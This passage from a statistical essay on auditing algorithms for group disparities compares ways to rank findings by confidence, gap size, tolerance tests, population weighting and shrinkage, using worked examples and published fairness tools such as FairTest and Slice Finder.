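Suppose an auditor initially thinks a group is equally likely to have this gap or none. If the test has a 5% false alarm rate, a non-significant result with 5 qualifying people lowers the probability of a gap only from 50% to 49%. With 120 people, the probability falls to 5%.

The choice of test also affects whether a real difference is detected. *FairTree* (2026) simulated 500 people with a true difference between two groups and compared two tests. A permutation test, which shuffles the data to see what chance would produce, had low power whatever the size of the minority group. A fluctuation test had high power even when the minority made up only 20% of the sample.

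### The case for ordering by size

The harm a gap does to each person depends on its size, however little data the auditor has. If group D's gap is real, the system approves its members half as often as members of the reference group. This is just as bad for each of them as it would be if the group had half a million members.

Ordering by confidence makes it harder for a small group to get attention, because it needs a larger gap to reach the same rank. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue for what they call minimal justice, which means that a standard of fairness should not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. Their main target is a metric that multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass if the group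 made up less than 1% of the population. Ordering by confidence also puts small groups at a disadvantage, but less severely. A group can also be small in the data but large in the population, and disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data.

Requiring strong evidence can also reward a company for collecting little data. Himmelreich and colleagues describe an optimist, who presumes that a system treats every group well enough until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. The 90% interval for D's approval rate runs from 9% to 41%, so if the required rate were 40%, the optimist would pass the system and the pessimist would fail it. If D's true rate is below 40%, more data could show this, so under the optimist's rule the company is safer if it doesn't collect any more.

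The researchers tested this incentive on 18 datasets and found that the optimist's score generally rose as they added data. But they also trained the models on the extra data, which improved the models. An auditor who only collects a larger sample does not improve the system, so the incentive to avoid auditing may be stronger than these results suggest.

These are good reasons to pay attention to small groups, but they do not justify ranking them by raw estimates. Ordering by size reflects what people experience only to the extent that the estimates are accurate. With 20 people per group, investigators could spend months on apparent 30-point gaps that do not exist, while a small group with a real problem waits.

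Trying to correct noisy gaps can also waste effort when the disparity is real. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* tested a training method that penalises every measured gap, regardless of the evidence for it. In the smallest groups with a true gap of 15 points, the method reduced the average measured gap by 9.0 points on the training data but by only 3.7 points on new data, because much of the apparent improvement came from fitting noise.

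### What the usual remedies cost small groups

The simplest remedy is a minimum group size. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports a group's selection rate only if the group has at least 100 records. For error rates, it also requires at least 30 people who meet the criterion and 30 who do not. These minimums still allow very noisy comparisons. The two smallest groups in its diabetes data had 43 and 31 hospital visits that led to readmission. If the true positive rates were near 50%, the minimum detectable gap between these groups would be about 33 percentage points.

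A minimum group size set as a percentage works worse. New York's 2% rule would let an auditor of Barcelona's 497,000 records leave out groups of nearly 10,000, even though groups that size are large enough to detect a gap of about one percentage point in shortlisting rates. In an audit of 1,000 people, the same rule would keep a group of 20. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups may marginalise them further.

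Pooling keeps these people in the audit but can hide how the system treats them. Suppose an auditor merges D's 20 people, who have an approval rate of 25%, with 180 people from other groups whose rate is 50%. The combined rate is 47.5%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 2.5. *SureMap* (2024) instead keeps a separate estimate for each group and makes it less noisy by using data from other groups, or from other organisations that use the same model. A small group's estimate then partly describes other people, so a group that the system treats unusually badly can look more typical than it is.

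Collecting more data avoids both problems. Auditors of language models can often write more test cases, but an employer cannot create more applicants. Detecting a 5-point gap at approval rates near 50% requires about 1,560 people per group. If 20 members of a group applied each year, reaching that number would take 78 years. If the gap is real, it keeps affecting people while the auditor waits. Members of small groups are also easier to identify from their records, so gathering more details about them carries a greater privacy risk.

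Giving auditors counts for each group with random noise added, instead of individual records, can limit that risk. Zaccour and colleagues found that this worked well with samples above 5,000, even with strong privacy protection. For a small group, though, the noise can obscure the result. At a moderate privacy setting in their experiments, the noise in each count is typically about 3 people, or 14 percentage points in a group of 20.

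*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a small group's result as unresolved if it isn't statistically significant, and looking for other kinds of evidence, such as the decision procedure, its inputs and the organisation's documents. An investigator could find a rule like Earnest's green card requirement by reading the lender's policies, even if it affected few applicants.

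## When is a gap large enough to matter?

An auditor who ranks findings by size must first choose a measure of size, and different measures can produce different rankings. Suppose one system approves 1% of a group and 2% of its reference group, while another approves 50% and 60%. The second system has the larger gap in percentage points (10 versus 1), but the first has the larger gap by ratio, because it approves the group at half the reference group's rate, compared with five-sixths in the second.

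| Measure | 1% against 2% | 50% against 60% | Pair with the larger disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in approval rates | 1 point | 10 points | 50% against 60% |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1% against 2% |
| Ratio of refusal rates | 1.01 | 1.25 | 50% against 60% |
| Odds ratio for approval | 0.49 | 0.67 | 1% against 2% |

The difference between two groups' selection rates measures how many people lose out, while the ratio measures how far each member's chances fall. If the rates are 2% and 1%, 10 in every 1,000 members of the lower-rate group lose out, and each member's chances are half what they would be in the other group. If the rates are 60% and 50%, 100 in every 1,000 lose out, but each member's chances are only a sixth lower.

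Two real audits show the same reversal. For mid-salary jobs in Barcelona, the gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates was 2 points, with a ratio of 0.79. The gap between Black and White applicants screened by pymetrics was 5.8 points, with a ratio of 0.90. The pymetrics gap ranks first by difference, but the Barcelona gap ranks first by ratio. If the auditor divides refusal rates instead, the pymetrics gap ranks first again, with a ratio of 1.14 compared with 1.02 for Barcelona.

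Health researchers face the same problem when they compare disease rates. *Using Inequality Measures to Incorporate Environmental Justice into Regulatory Analyses* points out that a ratio depends on whether one counts people who have a disease or people who don't, and advises decision-makers to define the outcome consistently. The odds ratio avoids this problem. The odds of approval are the approval rate divided by the refusal rate, so swapping approvals for refusals only inverts the ratio, from 0.67 to 1.5. But readers easily mistake an odds ratio for a ratio of rates. In the second pair, they could take 0.67 to mean that the group is two-thirds as likely to be approved, when it is 83% as likely.

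### Choosing between differences and ratios

Than (2026), in *No-Free-Fairness*, prefers ratios to differences because a difference can hide disproportionate harm when an error is rare. But a ratio of two tiny rates may reflect negligible fluctuations, so Than sets a minimum value for the denominator. With a minimum of 1%, error rates of 5% and 0.1% give a ratio of 5 instead of 50, which still indicates a serious disparity. Rates of 0.02% and 0.01% give 0.02 instead of 2, so the finding ranks lower.

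Ratios are also noisy when approvals are rare, even in fairly large groups. With 1,000 people per group, the pair at 1% and 2% has 10 and 20 approvals, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 1.06. For the pair at 50% and 60%, it runs from 0.77 to 0.90. Ranking by ratio therefore tends to put rare outcomes near the top, for much the same reason that ranking by difference moves small groups up. *Quantifying Inequalities in Childhood Immunization Using Summary Measures of Health Inequality* found that ratios were sensitive to small denominators in data from 92 countries.

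Whether a system appears to be improving can depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. Suppose wrongful refusals fall from 20% to 12% in one group and from 10% to 5% in another. The difference shrinks from 10 percentage points to 7, but the ratio grows from 2 to 2.4. Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, note that studies seldom present both measures, although the choice can change whether a gap appears to be growing or shrinking.

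*Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities* (Houweling, Kunst and colleagues, 2007) found no consensus on which measure is most meaningful, and *Measuring health inequalities in the context of sustainable development goals* recommends calculating both relative and absolute measures. The simplest solution for an audit is to print the two underlying rates, so that a reader can work out any of these measures. The difference between the rates is the better default for ordering findings, because multiplying it by the number of people gives the number affected. The ratio between them deserves more weight when the system hands out something scarce, such as a job that only 2% of applicants get.

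### Why "small", "medium" and "large" fit badly

Researchers often standardise an effect, which means dividing it by how much individuals vary, so that they can compare outcomes measured in different units. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed labels for the results. For two rates, Cohen's measure is

h = 2 arcsin √p1 − 2 arcsin √p2

and values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 count as small, medium and large. A fall in approvals from 50% to 25%, as in finding D, gives 0.52, or "medium". A fall from 2% to 1% also halves a person's chances, but it gives 0.08, well below "small". B's gap of 6 points gives 0.12, so it too falls short of "small".

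Correlations are also hard to judge, because the same approval ratio can produce different correlations. *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek, 2015) converts an approval ratio of 0.8, the threshold in US guidelines, into a correlation between group membership and approval. With two groups of equal size, the correlation is 0.111 when the system approves half of all applicants and 0.037 when it approves a tenth. The correlation also depends on the group's share of the population. At a 50% approval rate, it falls to 0.067 if the disadvantaged group makes up only 10% of applicants, so the same treatment looks milder when the group is small.

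A small standardised effect can matter a great deal. In a large trial of aspirin, heart attacks fell from 2.16% to 1.27%, a correlation of only 0.035, and the researchers ended the trial early because the benefit was so clear. *Effect Sizes* recommends reporting unstandardised effects wherever possible. A gap in approval rates is already easy to understand in percentage points, so an auditor gains little by standardising it.

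### How many people does a gap affect?

Multiplying the gap in approval rates by the number of people in the disadvantaged group gives the number of additional approvals the group would have received at the reference group's rate.

| Finding | People in the group | Gap (points) | Fewer approvals | 95% interval | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500,000 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 1,500 to 3,500 | 5.0 |
| B | 2,000 | 6 | 120 | 58 to 182 | 3.8 |
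| C | 100 | 15 | 15 | 1 to 29 | 2.2 |
| D | 20 | 25 | 5 | −1 to 11 | 1.7 |

This gives the same order as ranking by confidence. A's gap is the smallest per person but by far the largest in total, at about 2,500 refusals, so it is not trivial. A's total is still the largest after allowing for sampling error, because the low end of its interval is far above the high end of B's.

The two orders agree because both reward large groups. With n people per group, z grows with gap × √n and the count grows with gap × n, so

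fewer approvals = z × √n × √( p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2) )

If two findings have similar approval rates, the one with the higher z and the larger group must also have the higher count. The two rankings can differ when the finding with the smaller group has the higher z. A 5-point gap with 10,000 people per group has a z of about 7, so it ranks above A on confidence, but it means only 500 fewer approvals. The rankings can also differ when the findings have very different approval rates. With 10,000 people per group, rates of 1% and 2% give a z of 5.8 and 100 fewer approvals, so this finding ranks above B on confidence and below it on count.

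The match also fails when the audit covers only a sample, because the standard error depends on how many people the auditor examined and the harm depends on how many the system judges. If D's 20 people were a sample from a group of 40,000, a 25-point gap would mean 10,000 fewer approvals, but z would still be 1.7 and the interval for that count would run from about −1,600 to 21,600. In audits of language models, the test cases are invented, so Gemma's 87 fewer yeses for men affected nobody. To estimate how many people such a gap would affect, an auditor needs to know how many real decisions employers make with the model.

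The count also assumes that the system can approve more people. If A's system has a fixed number of places, equalizing the rates would move about 1,250 approvals from the reference group to the other group, which is half the figure in the table.

Ranking findings by the count of lost approvals disadvantages small groups more than ranking by confidence does. Even if the system refused all 20 members of D's group, they would lose only 10 approvals compared with the reference rate, and D would still rank below B. Himmelreich and colleagues' objection to weighting gaps by a group's share of the population applies here too. The count is useful alongside the gap but should not replace it.

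### Do small gaps add up?

Psychologists have long argued over whether small effects matter in research on the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task meant to measure automatic associations, such as those between race and good or bad qualities. One meta-analysis put the average correlation between scores on race tests and discriminatory behaviour at 0.236, and a later one by critics put it at 0.148. Greenwald and colleagues argued that even the lower figure could matter if the bias affected many people, or the same people repeatedly.

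For many people, they used data on police stops in New York. With a correlation of 0.148, they estimated that the difference between stops of Black and White people would be 9,976 a year lower if every officer scored one standard deviation below the average on the test instead of one above it. For repeated decisions, they compared the chances of getting through k decisions without a single bad outcome:

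cumulative gap = pm^k − pp^k

If the majority group has a 99% chance of a good outcome at each decision and the disadvantaged group has a 98% chance, the gap in their chances of getting a good outcome every time grows from 1 percentage point after one decision to 4.7 points after 5 and 17.4 points after 25.

*Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, by the team behind the lower estimate, replies that these thought experiments rest on "untested and arguably untenable assumptions". A critic on the website Replication Index adds that the argument treats a correlation as a cause, and reports that the estimated correlation had fallen to 0.097 by 2019. An audit avoids part of this dispute because it measures gaps in decisions directly instead of predicting them from a psychological test. If A's gap is real, simple multiplication gives the 2,500 missing approvals.

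A claim that a gap accumulates over repeated decisions needs more evidence, because it depends on how a refusal affects a person's later chances. The formula assumes that decisions are independent and that one bad outcome is enough to fail. With A's approval rates of 50% and 49.5%, the gap under this formula shrinks from 0.5 percentage points after one decision to about 0.15 after five, because few people in either group get five approvals in a row. The ratio of the two rates worsens, though, from 0.99 to 0.95. If a person needs only one approval in five attempts, the gap also shrinks, to about 0.16 points.

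Algorithms may violate the independence assumption completely. If a model always gives the same person the same answer, and approves 99% of one group and 98% of another, the share of people refused at least once is still 1% and 2% after 25 decisions. The gap stays at one percentage point, but the model refuses the same people all 25 times. An auditor can test for this by linking each person's records across decisions.

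The best-known model of how small biases accumulate is a 1996 computer simulation by Martell, Lane and Emrich. It models a company with eight levels and gives men slightly better performance ratings on average. In each round, the top-rated employees move up. A small difference in average ratings makes a larger difference among the highest ratings, so each round of promotions filters out relatively more women. According to *Cautions in Interpreting Variance Explained*, a bias that explains only 1% of the variance in promotions could produce large differences at the top.

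In *Insidious Nonetheless*, Du, Nordell and Joseph (2021) replaced the general bias with six specific ones, such as giving women less credit for a successful project. Men gained about 3% more credit than women on average and came to dominate the upper levels. Small, frequent biases had more effect than larger, rarer ones, such as giving men more of the special assignments that counted three times as much as an ordinary project.

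These results depend heavily on how the simulated company works. Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007), in *Simulating Gender Stratification*, found that smaller companies tended to keep more women at the top, partly because reaching the top took fewer rounds of competition. Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, replicated the 1996 simulation and found that the large male advantage required decades of typical promotion cycles, a constant bias, and a low, random rate of departures. The bias had less effect when departures depended more on performance. Mitchell and Oswald had also worked on the critics' meta-analysis, but their result is a useful check because it identifies facts an employer can look up, such as how often people leave and why.

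Small gaps can accumulate, but an auditor should not assume that they do. Anyone who claims that a half-point gap matters because it is repeated should report how many decisions each person faces and give evidence that earlier refusals reduce later chances.

### Setting a tolerance

A tolerance is the smallest gap that the auditor or regulator has declared worth acting on. One way to set it is to find the gap at which the harm equals the cost of investigating and fixing the system:

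tolerance = cost of the fix / (people judged × harm per error)

Consider an invented benefits service that wrongly refuses some eligible applicants. A typical group has 5,000 eligible applicants over the year that the system will remain in use. Three quarters of those wrongly refused win on appeal and lose about €200 from the delay. The other quarter never appeal and lose €3,000. The average harm is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 3,000 = €900. If investigating and fixing a disparity costs €90,000, then

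tolerance = 90,000 / (5,000 × 900) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

The tolerance depends heavily on whether errors can be reversed. It would be 9 points if everyone won on appeal, since the harm would then be €200 per error, and 0.6 points if nobody could appeal. Keeping the system in use for a second year would double the number of people judged and halve the tolerance.

The service should apply the 2-point tolerance to every group, so that all members get the same protection, rather than recalculate it for each group. For a group of 100, the formula gives a tolerance of 100 points, so the service could wrongly refuse every eligible member before a fix paid for itself. But a single tolerance can miss widespread harm. A half-point gap in a group of 500,000 eligible applicants would fall below it, yet would cause €2.25 million in harm at €900 per error. A service with groups that large should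 also set a limit on the total number of people affected.

Some harms have no obvious price. Menghani, McFowland and Neill (2023), in *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact*, suggest asking a policy-maker to choose between two systems that predict reoffending. Suppose the first wrongly labels 30% of one group and 20% of another as high risk, while the second wrongly labels the same share of both. The policy-maker says how high that shared rate would have to be before the first system became preferable. The answer gives the cost of disparity relative to the cost of one false positive:

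relative cost = (4 × answer − 2 × 30 − 2 × 20) / (30 − 20)

A policy-maker who answers 27% would accept a rise in the average error rate from 25% to 27% to remove a 10-point gap. That answer gives a value of 0.8.

Menghani and colleagues then allow a gap in false positive rates up to a multiple of the difference in the groups' underlying risk. If false negatives and false positives are weighted equally, the multiplier is (1 + 1) / 0.8 = 2.5. Suppose everyone in one group has a 51% chance of reoffending, everyone in another has a 49% chance, and the system labels anyone above 50% as high risk. The false positive rates are 100% and 0%. The 2-point difference in risk allows a gap of only 5 points, so the system fails. This method is useful when groups differ in risk, but it allows no gap when their risk is equal. An auditor would still need a tolerance for trivial differences in that case.

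Whoever answers for the decisions, such as the agency that pays the benefits or its regulator, should set the tolerance after consulting people who have been through the process. The vendor can estimate the cost of a fix but has an interest in a high tolerance. The auditor can say whether the data are good enough to check whether a gap exceeds the tolerance. If the service wrongly refuses about 10% of eligible applicants, the minimum detectable gap is about 1.7 points with 5,000 people per group, so an audit could usually detect a 2-point gap. With 100 people per group, the minimum is about 12 points, so the audit could not check a 2-point tolerance.

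The responsible body should publish the tolerance before anyone sees the results, along with the outcome, reference group and measure it applies to. A company that already knows its largest gap is 2.4 points can find reasons to prefer a tolerance of 2.5 points, or to switch from approval rates to refusal rates if that makes the ratio look better. A tolerance copied from another service may not fit, just as a fairness threshold can fail in a different population. If the cost or harm estimates turn out to be wrong, the body can correct the tolerance for the next audit and explain the change.

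## Can one ordering take account of both confidence and size?

A tolerance separates the gaps worth acting on from the rest, but it applies to true gaps, and an auditor has only estimates. Several rules use each finding's estimated gap and its uncertainty to rank the findings in a single list. The table shows how five of them treat findings A to D, whose gaps are 0.5, 6, 15 and 25 points.

| Rule | Result | Choice that drives the result |
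|---|---|---|
| Drop findings that are not significant, then order by gap | C, B, A (D dropped) | Significance threshold |
| Order by the lower end of the 95% interval | B, C, A, D | Confidence level |
| Test against a tolerance of 2 points | B and C pass, D narrowly misses, A fails | Tolerance |
| Multiply the gap by the group's share of the population | A, B, C, D | How heavily group size counts |
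| Shrink noisy gaps towards zero | B, C, D, A | Assumed spread of the true gaps |

Four of the five rules put B and C in the top two places, which is a good reason to investigate both. The rules disagree mainly about A and D, the findings at opposite ends of the confidence and size orderings. Each rule contains a number that someone has to choose, and a different choice can make some of these lists match one of the original orderings.

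### Filtering by significance

The simplest rule removes every finding with a p-value above 0.05 and lists the rest from largest gap to smallest. This removes D, which has a p-value of 0.09, and leaves C, B and A.

Once a finding passes the filter, its uncertainty no longer affects its rank. C ranks first with an estimate of 15 points, even though its interval starts at 1.5 and small-group estimates that only just reach significance tend to be too large. If the system had approved 37 of the 100 people in C's group instead of 35, the p-value would have been 0.06, and C would have been left out instead of ranked first.

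The choice of threshold has the same effect. A Bonferroni correction for four tests lowers it to 0.0125, which removes C and leaves B and A. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 5% keeps C, because the third-smallest of four p-values only needs to be below 0.0375. Disparities in small groups must be large to pass the filter in any of these versions. With 20 people per group and a reference rate of 50%, even the uncorrected filter requires a gap of at least 30 percentage points.

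*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, a tool that looks for subgroups, or slices, where a model's predictions are worse than for everyone else. A slice must be statistically significant and have a standardised effect above a threshold that the user sets. Slice Finder sorts the slices that qualify by how many conditions it takes to describe them, fewest first, so "men" comes before "men aged 30 in Germany". Among equally simple slices, it puts those with more data points first, and it uses the size of the effect only to break any remaining ties.

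The Slice Finder example is a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. Three of the slices shown meet an effect threshold of 0.2: men (20,000 people, effect 0.28), people with a master's degree (1,600 people, effect 0.23) and people with a doctorate (400 people, effect 0.33). Slice Finder would list them in that order, so the slice with the largest effect would come last. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would leave only the people with doctorates.

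The same rule is similarly unstable for A to D, whose standardised gaps are 0.01, 0.12, 0.31 and 0.53. D is excluded because its gap is not statistically significant. A threshold of 0.1 ranks B first and C second, while a threshold of 0.2 leaves only C.

Chung and coauthors considered scoring each slice by a weighted sum of its size and its extra prediction error. They decided against it because users would struggle to choose the weights when it isn't clear how size relates to error. This objection is reasonable, but listing larger slices first doesn't avoid the trade-off. Among equally simple slices that pass both tests, a slice with one more person ranks above another even if its effect is much smaller.

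A later tool, *FairTree*, sets no minimum effect size. It repeatedly splits people into two groups at the point with the smallest p-value and stops when no split is significant after a Bonferroni correction. Like the confidence ordering, it will therefore pick out tiny gaps if the audit is large enough. Its advantage is that it distinguishes predictions that are consistently too high or too low for a group from predictions that are merely less reliable.

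FairTree's better version uses a fluctuation test. It sorts people by an attribute such as age, adds up their prediction errors in that order, and checks whether the running total strays further than expected by chance. In the simulations of 500 people, the test's power fell from 91% to 32% when the minority made up 10% of the sample instead of 20%.

The same simulations show that a tool can be hard to tune. SliceLine, another program that searches for slices, has a setting that controls the minimum relative effect. In the first simulation, it found nothing at its default setting, even when the planted differences were large. When there were no differences to find, a more sensitive setting led it to flag something in 94% of samples of 100 people, but in only 3% of samples of 1,000. The best setting depended on the sample size and the effect size, and an auditor does not know the effect size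 in advance.

### Ordering by the lower end of the interval

Another approach ranks each finding by the smallest gap that is still reasonably compatible with the data:

lower end = gap − k × standard error

For a 95% interval, k is 1.96. The lower ends are 2.9 points for B, 1.5 for C, 0.3 for A and −4.0 for D. Ranking by the lower end penalizes each finding in proportion to its standard error, so C no longer ranks on its full 15 points, and A can't rank high on precision alone.

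The confidence level determines how much uncertainty counts. Here are the lower ends, in points, at six levels.

| Confidence level | k | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw gap) | 0 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 | D, C, B, A |
| 80% | 1.28 | 0.4 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | C, D, B, A |
| 90% | 1.64 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.7 | C, B, D, A |
| 95% | 1.96 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.5 | −4.0 | B, C, A, D |
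| 99% | 2.58 | 0.2 | 1.9 | −2.8 | −13.1 | B, A, C, D |
| 99.98% (corrected for 267 tests) | 3.74 | 0.13 | 0.12 | −10.8 | −30.2 | A, B, C, D |

The first row orders the findings by size and the last orders them by confidence. Correcting the intervals for 267 comparisons puts the half-point gap back at the top. The correction is useful for deciding which gaps to report as established, but a fixed level such as 90% or 95% works better for ranking, because a finding's place then doesn't depend on how many other comparisons the auditor ran.

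Ranking by the lower end of the confidence interval still puts small groups at a disadvantage. Suppose two groups have true approval rates of 40% and 50%, a gap of 10 points. With 2,000 people per group, the lower end of the 95% interval for the gap averages 6.9 points. With 100 per group, it averages −3.7. Ranking by the upper end would favour small groups, and for A to D it gives the same order as ranking by size.

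### FairTest and its pricing report

Tramèr, Atlidakis and colleagues (2015), in *FairTest*, built an early tool that combines the two rules above. It works in five steps:

1. FairTest splits the data into two parts, one for searching and one for testing.
2. In the first part, it divides people into smaller and smaller subgroups, looking for those where the outcome is most strongly associated with a protected attribute such as race or income.
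3. In the second part, it calculates a p-value and a confidence interval for each association, and corrects both for the number of tests.
4. It drops subgroups with a corrected p-value above 0.05 and ranks the rest by the lower end of the corrected interval.
5. It reports a subgroup only if the effect there is stronger than in the larger groups that contain it.

The researchers demonstrated the tool on a simulated online pricing scheme like one used by the retailer Staples, which gave discounts to customers who lived near a competitor's store. They used US census data to check whether people earning less than $50,000 were more likely to be charged the high price. FairTest measured the association with normalised mutual information, which is 0 if income and price are independent and 1 if income completely determines price. The table shows the three groups in their sample report.

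| Group | People | High price, lower income | High price, higher income | Gap (points) | p-value | Interval for the association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 494,436 | 6.1% | 5.7% | 0.5 | 3.34 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0001 to 0.0005 |
| White Californians | 23,532 | 7.8% | 4.4% | 3.5 | 2.31 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.0051 to 0.0203 |
| Black men in New York | 2,198 | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.3 | 7.72 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0040 to 0.0975 |

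The overall gap resembles finding A because it is half a point and the evidence for it is overwhelming. Ordering by p-value would place it above the gap for Black men in New York, which is seven times as large. FairTest prints the overall result first as a baseline, but ordering by the lower end of the confidence interval would put it last.

The order of the two subgroups is less clear. The counts in the report give an estimated association of about 0.046 for Black men in New York and 0.011 for White Californians. In New York, the lower-income men were 4.9 times as likely to get the high price as the higher-income men, compared with 1.8 times in California. FairTest still ranks California first because New York's smaller sample widens its confidence interval, putting the lower end at 0.0040, just below California's 0.0051. California also has the slightly larger gap in percentage points,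 so the order depends as much on the measure of disparity as on the ranking rule.

In the full pricing simulation, FairTest found 224 candidate subgroups, of which 100 were significant after correction. Only 21 appeared in the report, and the smallest of these had 211 people. The researchers also planted ten disparities at a time in a population of about a million. FairTest reliably found strong disparities affecting a few hundred people, but often missed weak ones in small groups. It reported only planted disparities.

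FairTest's rule would rank B first and A second, and would leave out C and D. C would fail the correction because its p-value, the third-smallest of the four, is 0.03 and needs to be below 0.025. Splitting the data would make it even harder for C to pass, because with half as many people its z would fall from 2.2 to about 1.5. D would not be considered, since FairTest ignores subgroups with fewer than 100 members.

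### Testing against a tolerance

The rules so far ask whether a gap differs from zero. A tolerance test instead asks whether it exceeds the smallest gap worth acting on:

z = (gap − tolerance) / standard error

The test is one-sided because the auditor only wants to know whether the gap is too large. A finding therefore passes at the 5% level if z is above 1.64. With a tolerance of 2 points, the results are as follows.

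| Finding | Gap minus tolerance (points) | z | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 2.5 | 0.006 | Passes |
| C | 13 | 1.9 | 0.03 | Passes |
| D | 23 | 1.6 | 0.06 | Narrowly misses |
| A | −1.5 | −15 | Almost 1 | Fails |

A and D both fail, but for different reasons. A's gap is almost certainly below 2 points, so it needs no further investigation under this tolerance. D's gap could be well above or below 2 points. If the system had approved four of the 20 people in D's group instead of five, D would have passed with a p-value of about 0.03. An auditor should therefore report D as unresolved and not group it with A.

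A finding passes this test exactly when the lower end of its 90% interval is above the tolerance. The lower ends are 3.6 points for C, 3.4 for B, 0.7 for D and 0.3 for A, so the same two findings, B and C, pass at any tolerance between 0.7 and 3.4 points. At a tolerance of 0.5 points D would also pass, and at 4 points no finding would.

Cherian and Candès used this kind of test in their audit of COMPAS, which covered 6,781 people. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above the average, and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false flags to 10%. The flagged groups included Black defendants, particularly younger ones, but also nearly every subgroup under 25, so an audit by race alone would not have shown how much of the problem concerned age.

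A tolerance also makes the error rate more meaningful, because a flag counts as correct only if the gap exceeds 5 points, rather than zero. In Cherian and Candès's simulations on census data, the rate of false flags stayed well below the 10% limit at every sample size tested, because few groups had gaps close to the tolerance.

The error limit can still change the list. With a 2-point tolerance, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure applied to A to D flags only B at a limit of 5%, but B, C and D at 10%. Cherian and Candès accept a looser limit for flagging a group than for certifying that its treatment is acceptable, because wrongly declaring a system fair does more harm than a false alarm. That argument supports using the 10% limit before an investigation and a stricter one before a penalty.

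Small groups remain at a disadvantage. With 100 people per group and rates near 50%, the measured gap must reach about 13.5 points to pass a 2-point tolerance. Large groups can also be at a disadvantage, since A fails despite its 2,500 lost approvals.

### Weighting by the group's share of the population

A system can treat men and women equally, and Black and White people equally, yet treat Black women badly. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this fairness gerrymandering in 2018 and proposed auditing a very large number of subgroups at once. To make this feasible, they multiplied each group's gap by its share of the population.

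In a population of one million, the groups in A to D make up 50%, 0.2%, 0.01% and 0.002%. The weighted gaps are 0.25, 0.012, 0.0015 and 0.0005 points, so the order is A, B, C, D. Each weighted gap equals the number of lost approvals divided by the population, so the rule has the same drawback for small groups as ranking by lost approvals.

Weighting a gap by the group's share of the population keeps the smallest groups from dominating the error. In a sample of n people, a group with share s has about s × n members, so the noise in its estimated gap is proportional to 1/√(s × n). Multiplying the gap by s makes the noise proportional to √(s/n), which shrinks as the group gets smaller. An auditor can then put a single limit on the error across all groups. Weighting also simplifies the calculation, so a computer can efficiently search some infinite collections of groups.

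Cherian and Candès use similar weights to calculate lower bounds that hold for every group simultaneously. They resample the data many times and record the largest weighted error in any group. This takes into account that groups overlap, which a Bonferroni correction does not. They then divide by the weights to get back to ordinary gaps. In the basic version, the amount subtracted from each gap is

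correction = constant / share²

A group with 10% of the data therefore gets a correction 25 times as large as a group with 50%, whereas an ordinary margin of error would be 2.2 times as large. The researchers describe the resulting bounds for small groups as practically unusable.

Their improved version rescales the errors so that the correction grows at the ordinary rate for all groups above a cutoff size, set at 1% of the data in their examples. In one simulation with 1,600 observations, the improved bounds confirmed 74% of the subgroups that met the required standard, up from 38%. But below the cutoff, halving a group's share still quadruples its correction. An auditor who used these bounds to order findings would therefore rank the smallest groups much lower than one who used ordinary intervals.

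A weight that grows more slowly than group size would help small groups, but it is hard to justify any particular one. Multiplying the gap by the square root of the group's size still gives the order A, B, C, D, while using the cube root gives B, C, D, A, and the data provide no basis for choosing between them.

### Shrinking noisy gaps

Shrinkage replaces each estimated gap with a best guess at the true one. The auditor first assumes how much true gaps vary. If they are centred on zero and follow a normal distribution, the best guess is

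shrunken gap = gap × spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

where the spread is the standard deviation of the true gaps. With a spread of 5 points, B keeps 91% of its gap, because 25 / (25 + 2.5) = 0.91. C keeps 34% and D only 10%. The shrunken gaps are 5.5 points for B, 5.2 for C, 2.6 for D and 0.5 for A.

Of the five rules, only shrinkage keeps D on the list and ranks it above A. It requires only that the best estimate of D's gap be larger than the best estimate of A's, whether or not D's gap is proven. This suits an auditor who is choosing what to investigate, because an investigation can provide better evidence.

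But the result depends on the assumed spread.

| Assumed spread (points) | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 0.4 | B, C, A, D |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 2.6 | B, C, D, A |
| 10 | 0.5 | 5.9 | 10.2 | 7.8 | C, D, B, A |
| 20 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 13.4 | 16.2 | D, C, B, A |

C overtakes B when the spread exceeds about 5.3 points. With hundreds of findings, an auditor can estimate the spread instead of guessing it, by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the measured gaps, but such an estimate would be nearly useless with only four findings. The order also depends on the assumed average gap. If the auditor expects it to be 3 points instead of zero, the order becomes C, B, D, A.

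As with SureMap, small groups that the system treats unusually badly are most at risk. The formula also assumes that true gaps are no larger in small groups than in large ones. If a model works worse for groups that are rare in its training data, this assumption is wrong, and the formula shrinks small groups' gaps too much.

### Grading instead of ranking

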